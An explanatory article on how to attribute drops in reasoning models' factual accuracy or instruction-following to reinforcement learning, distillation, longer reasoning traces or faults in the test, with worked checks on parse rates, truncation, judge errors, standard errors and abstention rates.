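# Finding the cause when a reasoning model gets worse at facts or instructions: reinforcement learning, distillation, long reasoning or the test itself

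## How reasoning models are trained, and what it means to blame one stage

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length, in a reasoning trace, before it answers. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated, or stated falsehoods as fact, more often than the older o1 (33% against 16% on one test). By contrast, the earlier *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 answered 30.1% of short factual questions correctly, compared with 24.9% for its ordinary chat model V3.

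OpenAI did not name a cause for the o3 result and wrote that finding one would take more research. When a model loses some ability after further training (a regression), people usually suspect reinforcement learning. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) opens its chapter on failures by stating that reinforcement learning induces hallucination. A few paragraphs later, it reports that researchers disagree about whether this happens when another kind of training has come first. Knowing the stages of training makes that disagreement easier to understand.

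### Three routes from a base model

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to chat or reason. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups reasoning models by how their developers trained them after pretraining.

Most flagship models get a cold start followed by reinforcement learning. The cold start is a round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce long reasoning traces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the next step, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes several complete attempts, or rollouts, at each question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. R1 and the Qwen3 and GLM-Z1 flagships were all trained this way, but in practice the process has more than two stages.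 DeepSeek trained R1 in four: a cold start on thousands of traces, RLVR, a second and larger round of SFT, and a second stage of reinforcement learning that mixed checkable answers with scores from a learned model of human preferences. Because R1 had two reinforcement learning stages, a claim that reinforcement learning caused a problem in R1 has to specify which stage it means.

Skipping the cold start produces an RL-only model. DeepSeek made R1-Zero this way, applying RLVR directly to V3-Base for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Developers seldom release RL-only models. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese halfway through, and Yao and colleagues note that RL-only models are mostly used to generate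 traces for other models' cold starts.

Distillation takes less compute. It is SFT on traces written by another, usually stronger model, the teacher, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. DeepSeek trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models this way on 800,000 samples. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that R1's own second round of SFT used about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 samples of other kinds, which is the same total. So a distilled student probably also learns from many samples that aren't reasoning traces.

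The training routes overlap. R1's cold-start traces began as rollouts of R1-Zero, which human annotators and V3 then rewrote for readability. The distilled models copy traces that reinforcement learning had already shaped. Reinforcement learning therefore indirectly influences even an "SFT-only" model, and could be the source of a fault in its traces.

### What the two kinds of training optimise

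For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of questions $X$ and example responses $Y$, SFT minimises the following loss, here in the notation of Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*:

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(Y_t \mid X, Y_{<t})\Big]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and the sum runs over all $T$ tokens of the response. The loss falls whenever the model gives more probability to the example's next token, whether that is a step of algebra, the word "wait" or somebody's date of birth. If the teacher's weights encode that date but the student's don't, the student still learns to write a date there without expressing doubt. This is the simplest way distillation could damage factual accuracy, but how much damage it does in practice has to be measured.

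RLVR works on on-policy data, that is, text sampled from the very model in training. The common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others for the same question. With $G$ rollouts and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and training raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. In the plain case, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out, $r_i$ is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

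Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts get the answer right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. These advantages depend only on the rewards. A correct rollout that recovers from a misremembered constant gets the same +1.73 as one without errors. The tokens stating that constant also get +1.73, because every token in a rollout has the same advantage. A rollout that ends in an abstention ("I don't know") gets the same −0.58 as a confident wrong answer. When all 16 rollouts succeed or all fail, the numerator is zero and the reward provides no training signal for that question.

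*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantage on questions where nearly all rollouts agree. For example, a single success among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of +3.87. Training therefore reinforces a lucky guess on a hard question more strongly than a routine success on an easier one.

Training can also depend on more than the final answer. Under process supervision, a grader scores intermediate steps too, and those scores affect the advantage. R1-Zero's reward had a second, equally weighted part for putting the trace between the required tags. The full GRPO objective also subtracts a KL penalty for drifting away from a reference model, measured by comparing the two models' output probabilities. In principle, that penalty could protect old abilities, including factual recall. But DeepSeek set its coefficient at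 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the reference moved along with the model being trained.

### The tests

Most of the evidence on regressions comes from a handful of tests.

- SimpleQA has 4,326 factual questions with short answers. Its makers collected them adversarially against GPT-4's responses, so scores run low.
- TriviaQA is an older and easier set of trivia questions, originally with a passage to read. Yao and colleagues drop the passage, which leaves the model to answer from memory.
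- PersonQA, which OpenAI uses in its system cards, asks about people on the basis of publicly available facts.
- IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format.
- HaluEval shows a model a piece of text and asks whether it contains made-up content, so it measures the spotting of hallucinations more than the recall of facts.

### Four suspects

Most people suspect that the cause is a reward based only on final answers. Such a reward doesn't penalize false statements made on the way to the answer, and it gives no credit for abstaining. Its effect on factual recall should also depend on which questions it covers, and this varies between developers. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data for R1 included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, nearly half of them on chemistry, along with 26,000 math problems and 17,000 coding problems, so some of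 R1's reward was for knowing facts.

Distillation data are a possible cause because training with the same loss on different traces can produce very different models. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-7B on correct solutions to one set of mathematics problems, generated either by a version of the same model that had been through RLVR or by the stronger Qwen3-14B. The base model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. It scored 19.4% after fine-tuning on the RLVR-trained version's solutions and 1.1% after fine-tuning on Qwen3-14B's.

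A longer trace might hurt performance even if the model has lost no knowledge, because it gives the model more room to abandon a right answer or get stuck. Yao and colleagues give an example from DeepMath-Zero, an RL-only model. When asked for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, it kept repeating one sentence about fear and never answered.

The remaining possible cause is an evaluation artifact, a change in score that comes from the test or its scoring rather than from a change in ability. The 1.1% on MMLU-Pro looks at least partly like one. The test has up to ten options per question, so random guessing would score about 10%. A model that scores far below that has probably stopped giving its answers in a form that the scorer can find. The base model's 9.2% is also suspect, as is any "gain" measured from it. If this reading is right, the traces from Qwen3-14B did change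 the model's behaviour, but we can learn very little from the score about what the model still knows.

### What "RLVR caused the drop" means

Saying that RLVR caused a drop means that the same model, trained in the same way but without RLVR, would not have dropped. That second model would come from a control arm, a training run identical to the one under study except for the suspected cause. Usually no such run exists. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control arm, since they compared released models and trained none themselves.

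Write $f$ for the score on some test. For a model that went through SFT and then reinforcement learning, the total change splits into two stage effects:

$$f(\text{base+SFT+RL}) - f(\text{base}) = [f(\text{base+SFT}) - f(\text{base})] + [f(\text{base+SFT+RL}) - f(\text{base+SFT})]$$

This equation holds for any test because the middle term cancels. Calculating the two brackets requires a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from between the stages. If the second bracket is negative, RLVR lowered this model's score on this training route. A fall in the total does not prove that RLVR lowered the score, because SFT may have caused the whole loss and RLVR may even have recovered some of it.

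The effect of reinforcement learning on its own is $f(\text{base+RL}) - f(\text{base})$, and measuring it requires a separate training run that skips the cold start. This effect may not equal the second bracket, and if it doesn't, the two stages interact. DeepSeek published scores for all four models needed for the comparison, and in those scores the stages hardly interact on one test but interact strongly on another.

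| Score in % | V3-Base | Cold start only (R1 Dev1) | RLVR only (R1-Zero) | Cold start, then RLVR (R1 Dev2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 20.1 | 17.8 | 30.3 | 28.2 |
| IFEval | 58.6 | 71.7 | 46.6 | 72.0 |

On SimpleQA, the cold start lowered the score by 2.3 points. RLVR added 10.4 points after the cold start and 10.2 without it, so the two effects are additive. Comparing only the first and last scores would show the total gain of 8.1 points but not the small loss from the cold start.

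On IFEval, by contrast, the effect of RLVR depended on the starting point. Applied directly to the base model, RLVR lowered the score by 12.0 points. After a cold start, which had itself added 13.1 points, RLVR raised it by only 0.3. The claims that RLVR damages instruction-following and that it leaves instruction-following alone can therefore both be true of the same base model. The interaction, which is the difference between RLVR's two effects, is 12.3 points, enough to hide the 12.0-point loss. The bookkeeping identity attributes the whole interaction to reinforcement learning only because that stage came second.

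The effect may depend on the starting point because RLVR can only strengthen behavior that appears in the rollouts, and a cold start changes what appears. A plausible reading of the IFEval scores is that R1-Zero's reward gave no credit for obeying a word limit, so any tendency the base model had to follow such instructions could fade. On this reading, the cold start had made orderly, conversational answers so common that RLVR had little else to strengthen. RLVR may also repair damage done by SFT, which a base model that never had SFT would not have. Hu and colleagues report several studies in which SFT hurt performance outside the training domain and later reinforcement learning recovered part of the loss.

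However, comparing DeepSeek's four models doesn't fully isolate the effect of each training stage. The two RLVR runs had different limits on trace length and different rewards, since the run after the cold start added a bonus for keeping the trace in one language. The cold-start data derive from R1-Zero, so the SFT scores already reflect some reinforcement learning indirectly. The base model's scores may be the least reliable, because a base model often needs worked examples in the prompt before it answers in a usable form (Yao and colleagues gave theirs three), and changing the prompt can itself change a score. The 12-point gap on IFEval is probably too large for these problems to explain away, but the 2.3-point gap on SimpleQA may not be.

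The phrase "in the same way" also needs a more exact meaning, because the measured effect of removing RLVR from a recipe depends on what replaces it. Hou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to other subjects better than SFT did when both used the same questions. But reinforcement learning used eight rollouts per question and SFT used one. When they gave SFT the same number of rollouts, about 138,000 including the failed ones, its scores on other subjects matched those of reinforcement learning. The first comparison had attributed to the method an effect of the amount of data. Blaming RLVR for a regression can be the same mistake if the control run simply stops early and so trains on less data.

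### Trace length as a mediator

Reinforcement learning produces long reasoning traces, so two of the four possible causes are linked. *DeepSeek-R1* shows that the average length of R1-Zero's responses rose steadily during training, although no part of the reward was based on length. When DeepSeek raised the response limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the finished R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, while GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training, averaged 711 tokens for its whole response.

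Statisticians call such a variable a mediator: it lies on the path from cause to effect. If RLVR lengthens traces and longer traces produce more false statements, then RLVR caused the drop and length caused the drop, and there is nothing to choose between. One can still ask how much of the effect runs through length. Let $f(M, \ell)$ be the score of model $M$ when its traces have length $\ell$, and write "short" for the usual length before RLVR and "long" for the usual length after it. Then

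$$f(\text{after}, \text{long}) - f(\text{before}, \text{short}) = [f(\text{after}, \text{short}) - f(\text{before}, \text{short})] + [f(\text{after}, \text{long}) - f(\text{after}, \text{short})]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the new weights at the old length, and the second is the effect of the extra length on the new model. If the score recovers when the trained model has to answer briefly, most of the drop comes from the extra length, and a user can avoid it without retraining. If the score stays low, the drop comes from the changed weights. This split is only approximate, because a model forced to stop early is doing something it wasn't trained to do, and its score may suffer for that reason alone.

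Distillation also lengthens traces, and more abruptly than reinforcement learning does, because the student learns to copy long examples from the first training step. A correlation between long traces and errors therefore does little to show which of the two stages caused the errors. Length is a separate explanation only when something other than the suspected stage has changed it, such as when two laboratories test the same model under different token limits.

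## Checking that the score drop is not a fault of the test

A fault in the test is the easiest of the four possible causes to rule out, because none of the checks below needs a training run and several need only published scores or the outputs saved from the original test. The checks are ordered roughly from least to most work, except for calculating chance error. That takes almost no work but comes last, because it is only worth doing on scores that have passed the other checks.

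| Check | Sign of a fault | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing level | A score well below random guessing | Published scores |
| Parsing | Many outputs in which the scorer finds no answer | Saved outputs |
| Truncation | Outputs that stop exactly at the token limit | Saved outputs |
| Judge errors | The judge model rejects more right answers from one model than from the other | Saved outputs and hand labels |
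| Template and examples | The drop shrinks or reverses under another prompt | New sampling |
| Decoding, hardware, software | The drop shrinks or reverses under other settings | New sampling |
| Contamination | The drop appears on old questions but not on new ones | New questions |
| Chance | The drop is within about two standard errors | Question counts, better with repeated runs |

### Scores below the guessing level

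A score far below random guessing usually means that the scoring program found no answer in many of the outputs and counted them as wrong, as with the 1.1% on MMLU-Pro. On a yes/no test, random guessing gets about 50%.

Let $r$ be the parse rate, the share of outputs in which the scorer finds an answer, and let $a$ be the accuracy of those answers. If unparsed outputs count as wrong, the score is $s = r\,a$. If the parsed answers are at least as accurate as guessing, which has accuracy $g$, then $r \le s/g$. A published score can therefore give an upper bound on the parse rate, even when the parse rate is not reported.

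Two comparisons of distillation with reinforcement learning on mathematics contain scores like this. Hou and colleagues report one on MMLU-Pro. The other is in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, where Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base both ways and tested the resulting models on HaluEval, among other benchmarks.

| Test and guessing level | Model | Score in % | Highest parse rate if parsed answers are no worse than guesses |
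|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, 10% | Base | 9.2 | 92% |
| | After reinforcement learning | 45.7 | no limit |
| | After SFT on Qwen3-14B traces | 1.1 | 11% |
| HaluEval, 50% | Base | 35.7 | 71% |
| | After reinforcement learning | 40.7 | 81% |
| | After distillation | 2.3 | 5% |

The interpretation of the HaluEval rows depends on whether guessing would score 50%. Huan and colleagues report in an appendix that they averaged accuracy over three tasks, with no worked examples in the prompt, one response per question, and greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token). They don't say how they extracted answers from the responses or what share of responses they could parse. HaluEval's standard question-answering, dialogue and summarization tasks all ask for a yes or a no, so guessing would score 50% if those were the three tasks. In that case, all three models, including the base model,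 scored below guessing, and the 5-point gain after reinforcement learning could come entirely from more of the answers being parseable.

Other scores from Huan and colleagues are also evidence against lost knowledge. The developer's finished version of Qwen3-14B scored 5.5% on HaluEval when it wrote a reasoning trace (thinking on) and 70.7% when it didn't (thinking off), with the same weights. Long traces can't fully explain the low scores, though, because a model distilled from a teacher's non-thinking responses scored 3.3%, and the base model Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.9%. The fall from 35.7% to 2.3% therefore shows that distillation changed what the model writes, but it is very weak evidence that the model got worse at spotting made-up content.

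The MMLU-Pro case looks similar. After SFT on Qwen3-14B's traces, Hou and colleagues' model also fell from 21.0% to 0.8% on MMLU-Pro+, a variant of the same test. But its scores changed much less on three other multiple-choice tests, going from 42.1% to 37.8% on ARC (school science), from 33.6% to 31.4% on HEAD-QA (medicine) and from 77.1% to 77.5% on PIQA (everyday physics). If the model had lost its science knowledge, these scores should have dropped sharply too.

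The difference is probably in how the tests produce a score. Both groups used the Language Model Evaluation Harness, an open-source testing package. By default, the package scores ARC, HEAD-QA and PIQA by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, so the model doesn't write anything. On MMLU-Pro, the model writes a full response, and the package searches it for a phrase such as "the answer is (C)".

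The results from Hou and colleagues' training mixtures fit this explanation. With 30% of the solutions from Qwen3-14B and the rest from the RLVR-trained model, the MMLU-Pro score was 21.3%. At 50% it was 3.8%, and at 70% it was 0.7%, while ARC stayed between 40% and 43%. An abrupt change in how the model ends its answers would explain a sudden collapse on one test more easily than a gradual loss of knowledge would. Reading a few dozen outputs would show whether this is the cause.

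### Rescoring the saved outputs

Rescoring begins by sorting each model's outputs into four groups: parsed answers, finished responses without a readable answer, responses that hit the token limit, and abstentions. The parse rate comes first in the report, followed by accuracy among parsed answers. With subscript 0 for the earlier model and 1 for the later one, the change in score splits exactly:

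$$s_1 - s_0 = (r_1 - r_0)\,a_0 + r_1\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

Suppose the parse rate falls from 95% to 70% while accuracy among parsed answers rises from 40% to 41%. The score drops from 38.0% to 28.7%. The lower parse rate accounts for a loss of 10.0 points, and the higher accuracy for a gain of 0.7.

Accuracy among parsed answers can mislead when a model gives parseable answers mainly to easy questions. It is fairer to compare the models only on questions where both gave a parseable answer. If $r$ is the parse rate and $a$ is the accuracy among parsed answers, the true accuracy lies between $r\,a$, if every unparsed answer was wrong, and $r\,a + (1-r)$, if every one was right. At a parse rate of 5%, these limits are 95 percentage points apart, so the score is almost useless as an estimate of true accuracy.

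The next step is to repair the extractor and use the same version for both models. It can be changed to accept more phrasings, or to treat "1/2" and "0.5" as equal. If it still can't find an answer, one can append a cue such as "The answer is" to the saved output and let the model complete it. On a multiple-choice test, comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options avoids extraction but removes most of the benefit of reasoning.

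IFEval needs more care because it measures the ability to produce the required format. It matters whether the scorer counts the reasoning trace as part of the response. Huan and colleagues print an example in which the user asks for a resignation email and tells the model to repeat the request before writing anything else. Their distilled model began by thinking aloud, which breaks the rule at the first word if the trace counts. But it then repeated itself for 3,120 tokens and never produced the email. Removing the trace before scoring would be fairer, but this response would still fail.

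### Traces that hit the token limit

A truncated response usually contains no final answer, so the scorer marks it wrong. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested small mathematical reasoning models while varying one test setting at a time. Lower token limits reduced accuracy on all three of their tests, and responses that came close to a limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong.

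A test's token limit can bias a comparison between stages if one stage teaches longer responses. Hou and colleagues capped responses at 8,192 tokens during reinforcement learning but allowed SFT examples of up to 16,000 tokens. A test with a short limit would cut off the distilled model's responses more often, and this truncation could have caused some or all of the 1.1% on MMLU-Pro.

It is better to rerun truncated questions with a much higher limit than to drop them from the comparison. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer responses were more often wrong even when the model finished them, probably in part because hard questions take longer. Dropping the longest responses would therefore inflate the score of whichever model writes more. If the model finishes and answers correctly in the rerun, the limit caused the error. If it keeps repeating itself, the error reflects a real fault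 in the model's behaviour.

### A drop that later training reversed

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, attributed a score drop to mismatched formats in the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 152,000 long reasoning traces mixed with 421,000 short worked solutions without traces. The resulting model averaged 27.5% over nine reasoning tests, while models trained with four other recipes averaged between 45.9% and 48.8%. After all five models went through the same RLVR stage, the model trained on mixed data had the highest average, 61.1%.

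Before RLVR, the mixed model sometimes skipped the trace and sometimes opened several separate traces in one response. Tang and colleagues found that the share of correctly formatted responses rose quickly during RLVR, and accuracy rose with it. They conclude that the earlier drop was a temporary effect of bad formatting and that the model had lost no ability.

The curve alone can't establish this, because RLVR was also training the model to solve problems. Accuracy among the correctly formatted responses before RLVR would have been a more direct test. A partial substitute is how often at least one of several attempts succeeds, since a model with an unstable format should still get some attempts right. On AIME 2024, the mixed model averaged 45.5% per attempt and a model fine-tuned only on traces averaged 73.3%. The gap narrowed to 83.3% against 90.0% when a problem counted as solved if any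 of 32 attempts succeeded. But on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, the gap was about 23 points by either measure. The two models' similar scores on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate science test, mean little. They were 71.7% and 68.7% when any of four attempts could count, and four random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 68% of the time.

Calling the drop an "artifact" also blurs the difference between answers the scorer can't read and answers that are wrong. One of the faulty responses that Tang and colleagues print skips the reasoning trace but ends with a boxed answer that their scorer could read. A wrong answer of that kind is a real error, made because the model didn't reason when it should have.

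Even so, the study shows that scores from an intermediate checkpoint can be badly misleading. On MMLU-Pro, the mixed model scored 56.6% before RLVR and the trace-only model 74.9%, which looks like severe damage from the short solutions. After RLVR, the mixed model scored 75.8% and the trace-only model 74.0%. These scores alone don't show how much of the mixed model's 19-point gain came from repairing the format.

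### Errors by a judge model

Some tests use a language model to mark the answers. SimpleQA, for example, has a judge compare each answer with a reference. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the judge rejects a share $m$ of right answers and accepts a share $f$ of wrong ones, the measured score is

$$s = p\,(1-m) + (1-p)\,f$$

When $m$ and $f$ are the same for both models, the judge's errors only shrink the difference between the models' scores. The judge can create an artificial drop only if its error rates differ between the models, for instance because one writes longer and more hedged answers. Suppose both models are right 30% of the time and the judge never accepts a wrong answer. If it rejects 2% of the earlier model's right answers and 10% of the later model's, the scores are 29.4% and 27.0%, a drop of 2.4 points even though accuracy is unchanged.

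To check the scoring, a person can mark a few hundred answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them. Scoring errors are quickest to find among the questions that went from right to wrong, but checking only those would bias the correction, so the sample should include just as many that went from wrong to right.

### Prompts, decoding and machines

A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions lost accuracy without their template. They also cite evidence that base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without one. Giving both models the same prompt can therefore favour one of them. Hou and colleagues applied the package's default chat template to every model, including the base model, which had not been trained to chat. That could partly explain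 why the base model scored only 9.2% on MMLU-Pro.

Worked examples in the prompt cause the same problem, since a reasoning model may not need examples that help a base model. The remedy is to test each model with each prompt. If the later model scores lower than the earlier one on each prompt, the prompt probably didn't cause the drop.

Decoding settings matter about as much. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, from 0 to 1 on nine models, and average accuracy moved by up to 15 points. Varying top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens, moved it by up to 8. They recommend using the best settings for each model, but the best score from eleven temperatures will be partly due to luck. Choosing the settings on a separate set of questions avoids this.

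Running the same model on five computing clusters changed its accuracy on AIME 2024 by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several runs. Two testing programs both scored one model at 26.6%, but they scored another at 22.2% and 17.7%. Much of that 4.5-point gap could be chance, since each program ran the 30 questions only three times. Running the two models being compared on the same machine with the same software removes this problem and takes almost no extra effort.

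All these figures come from mathematics tests, most of them very small. SimpleQA has over a hundred times as many questions as AIME 2024, so its scores vary less by chance. A larger test doesn't reduce the effect of a wrong template, because the template can affect every question in the same way.

### Contamination

A test is contaminated when its questions have leaked into the training data. If the earlier model had memorized some answers and later training made the model forget them, the score would fall even though the model had become no worse at answering new questions. A drop that appears on the old test but not on newly written questions of the same kind is a sign of contamination.

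Hochlehnert and colleagues found the same pattern in a score gain. Their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 20.7% on AIME 2024 and 8.7% on AIME 2025. LIMR, which was trained from it by reinforcement learning, scored 30.7% and 7.8%. It gained 10 points on the older test but none on the newer one, which they interpret as overfitting. We have to compare gains rather than raw scores because the base model also did worse on the 2025 test. Each test has only 30 questions, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

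Developers can remove test questions from their own fine-tuning data, as Tang and colleagues did, but the base model may already have been trained on those questions during pretraining.

### How large a drop has to be

A test is a sample of the questions someone could have asked. The standard error of a score estimates how much the score would vary if the test had used another sample of the same size:

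$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the score as a fraction and $n$ is the number of questions. At a score of 30%, the standard error is 8.4 points on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 and 0.7 points on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

For two models, the simplest calculation treats the scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. This is the unpaired comparison:

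$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

DeepSeek's cold start lowered the SimpleQA score from 20.1% to 17.8%. This 2.3-point drop is 2.7 times its unpaired standard error of 0.84 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. A difference in prompts still could.

In fact both models answer the same questions, and a paired comparison uses that. Let $b$ be the number of questions that the earlier model got right and the later one wrong, and $c$ the number that went the other way. The drop is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

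$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Questions that both models get right or both get wrong add nothing to the standard error of a paired comparison. Tang and colleagues' trace-only model fell from 74.89% to 73.95% on MMLU-Pro after RLVR, a net loss of about 113 correct answers out of roughly 12,000 questions. The unpaired standard error is 0.56 points, so the 0.94-point drop could easily be chance. Whether a paired comparison would change that depends on how many correct answers the model lost and gained, which they didn't publish. If it lost 600 and gained 487, the paired standard error would be 0.27 points and the drop would be convincing. If it lost 2,000 and gained 1,887, the standard error would be 0.52 points and the drop would remain doubtful. This is a good reason to save and publish the result for every question.

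Sampling also adds error, because a model that doesn't decode greedily gives different answers on different runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and reported a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between runs. Fifteen points seems too high for a 30-question test, where the standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points if answers to different questions vary independently. That figure may be the difference between the best and worst runs. Their ten-seed results for AIME 2024 show standard deviations of up to 8.9 points, still more than many claimed improvements. They recommend at least ten runs on small tests.

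Repeated runs don't add new questions. Running 30 questions 32 times each gives 960 answers, but treating them as 960 separate questions would put the standard error at 1.5 points when it could be as high as 8.4. The correct method is to average each model's attempts at each question, subtract one model's average from the other's, and divide the standard deviation of those differences by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions.

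Even a careful calculation of this kind applies only to the models tested. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their standard errors leave out variation between training runs, which they couldn't afford to measure. Repeating the same training with a different random seed might have produced a smaller drop, or none.

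## Separating wrong answers from fewer abstentions

A model can hallucinate more because it has lost knowledge or because it now answers questions it used to decline. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these causes because it counts abstentions and wrong answers the same way. Once unreadable and truncated outputs are dealt with, every remaining output is right, wrong or an abstention, and a report of a factual regression should give the change in all three shares.

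### One set of answers, several hallucination rates

Let $C$, $W$ and $U$ be the shares of questions that a model answers correctly, answers wrongly and leaves unanswered, so that $C + W + U = 1$. Five rates follow from them:

- accuracy, $C$
- wrong answers over all questions, $W$
- the attempt rate, $q = C + W$
- wrong answers over attempted questions, $e = W/(C+W)$
- wrong answers over all questions the model didn't get right, $W/(W+U)$.

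People call the second, fourth and fifth of these a "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests commercial models, uses the fifth. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't have the right one, but not how often it lacks the right answer. In September 2026 the lowest rate on the company's leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can reach 1% by declining nearly every question.

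### PersonQA: o1, o3 and o4-mini

In the system card for o3 and o4-mini (the test and safety report published with the models), OpenAI defines the hallucination rate only as "how often the model hallucinated" and doesn't give a denominator. Accuracy and hallucination rate can't both be shares of attempted questions, because they would then add up to 100%, and o1's add up to 63%. The simplest reading is that both are shares of all questions and that o1 abstained on the other 37%.

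| PersonQA, % | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| Wrong | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| Abstained | 37 | 8 | 16 |
| Attempt rate | 63 | 92 | 84 |
| Wrong, over attempted questions | 25 | 36 | 57 |
| Wrong, over questions not answered correctly | 30 | 80 | 75 |

The choice of rate changes the ranking. o4-mini has the most wrong answers of the three as a share of either all questions or attempted questions, but o3 is the worst by the measure Artificial Analysis uses.

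From o1 to o3, wrong answers rose by 17 points. Since $W = q\,e$, part of the rise comes from attempting more questions and the rest from erring more often per attempt. The attempt rate rose by 29 points. At o1's error rate of 25.4%, the extra attempts account for 7.4 points of the rise in wrong answers, and the higher error rate accounts for the other 9.6. At o3's error rate, the split is 10.4 and 6.6, so each part explains roughly half. If OpenAI's hallucination rate is a share of attempts rather than of all questions, the attempt rate rose from 56% to 88%, and extra attempts explain between 5 and 11 points of a 20-point rise in wrong answers.

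The higher error rate per attempt doesn't show that o3 has less factual knowledge than o1, either. Of every 100 questions, o1 declined to answer 37. Suppose o3 repeated all of o1's answers and also attempted 29 of those 37, getting 12 right and 17 wrong. That would produce exactly the published scores with no knowledge lost. But o3 would also get those scores if it answered all 29 correctly and gave wrong answers to 17 questions that o1 had answered correctly. Telling these cases apart requires results for each question, and OpenAI published only totals.

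According to OpenAI, o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones. The shares fit that explanation, but it doesn't cover which part of the training caused the behavior. OpenAI said more research was needed on that question.

OpenAI's o4-mini, by contrast, attempted more questions than o1, but its share of correct answers was 11 points lower. Extra guessing can't explain that drop. OpenAI attributes it to the model's size, since smaller models know less about the world.

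On SimpleQA the same shift is much smaller, because o1 already abstained rarely. It answered 47% of questions correctly and 44% wrongly. o3 answered 49% correctly and 51% wrongly, so it abstained on almost none. The share of questions attempted rose by 9 points, 2 from right answers and 7 from wrong ones.

Two further facts weaken PersonQA as evidence about reasoning training. As far as Willison (2025) could tell, OpenAI had shared no more details of the test, so outsiders can't calculate a standard error. And according to the press report *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025), GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, had a hallucination rate of 30%, close to o3's 33%.

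### Checks with saved outputs and new prompts

If both models' outputs are available, sorting the questions into a three-by-three table reveals more than comparing totals. The rows give the earlier model's result (right, wrong or abstained), and the columns give the later model's. Questions that moved from right to wrong are candidates for lost knowledge. Those that moved from abstained to wrong are new guesses. Those that moved from right to abstained reflect new caution, which lowers accuracy without adding false statements.

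A second check, which needs new sampling but no training, is to ask both models every question again with an instruction to give a best guess and never decline. If the later model is as accurate as the earlier one under that instruction, it has probably kept its knowledge and changed only in how often it declines to answer. The check fails if either model keeps declining, so the attempt rate should be reported here too.

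Long answers need a different count, because a biography can contain dozens of claims and a model can abstain by leaving some out. If each of $k$ claims is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^k$$

If a model makes 10 claims per response and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, 18% of its responses contain an error. If a new model makes 20 claims per response with a 1.5% error rate per claim, 26% of its responses contain an error, even though its individual claims are more reliable. Tests of long answers should therefore report errors per claim as well as errors per response.

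Shorter answers don't guarantee fewer errors. OpenAI updated its model GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026 to make replies shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the average reply on a set of health questions got 12% shorter, but the factual error rate rose on all six of OpenAI's measures. If replies on those measures also got shorter, extra claims can't explain the rise in errors.

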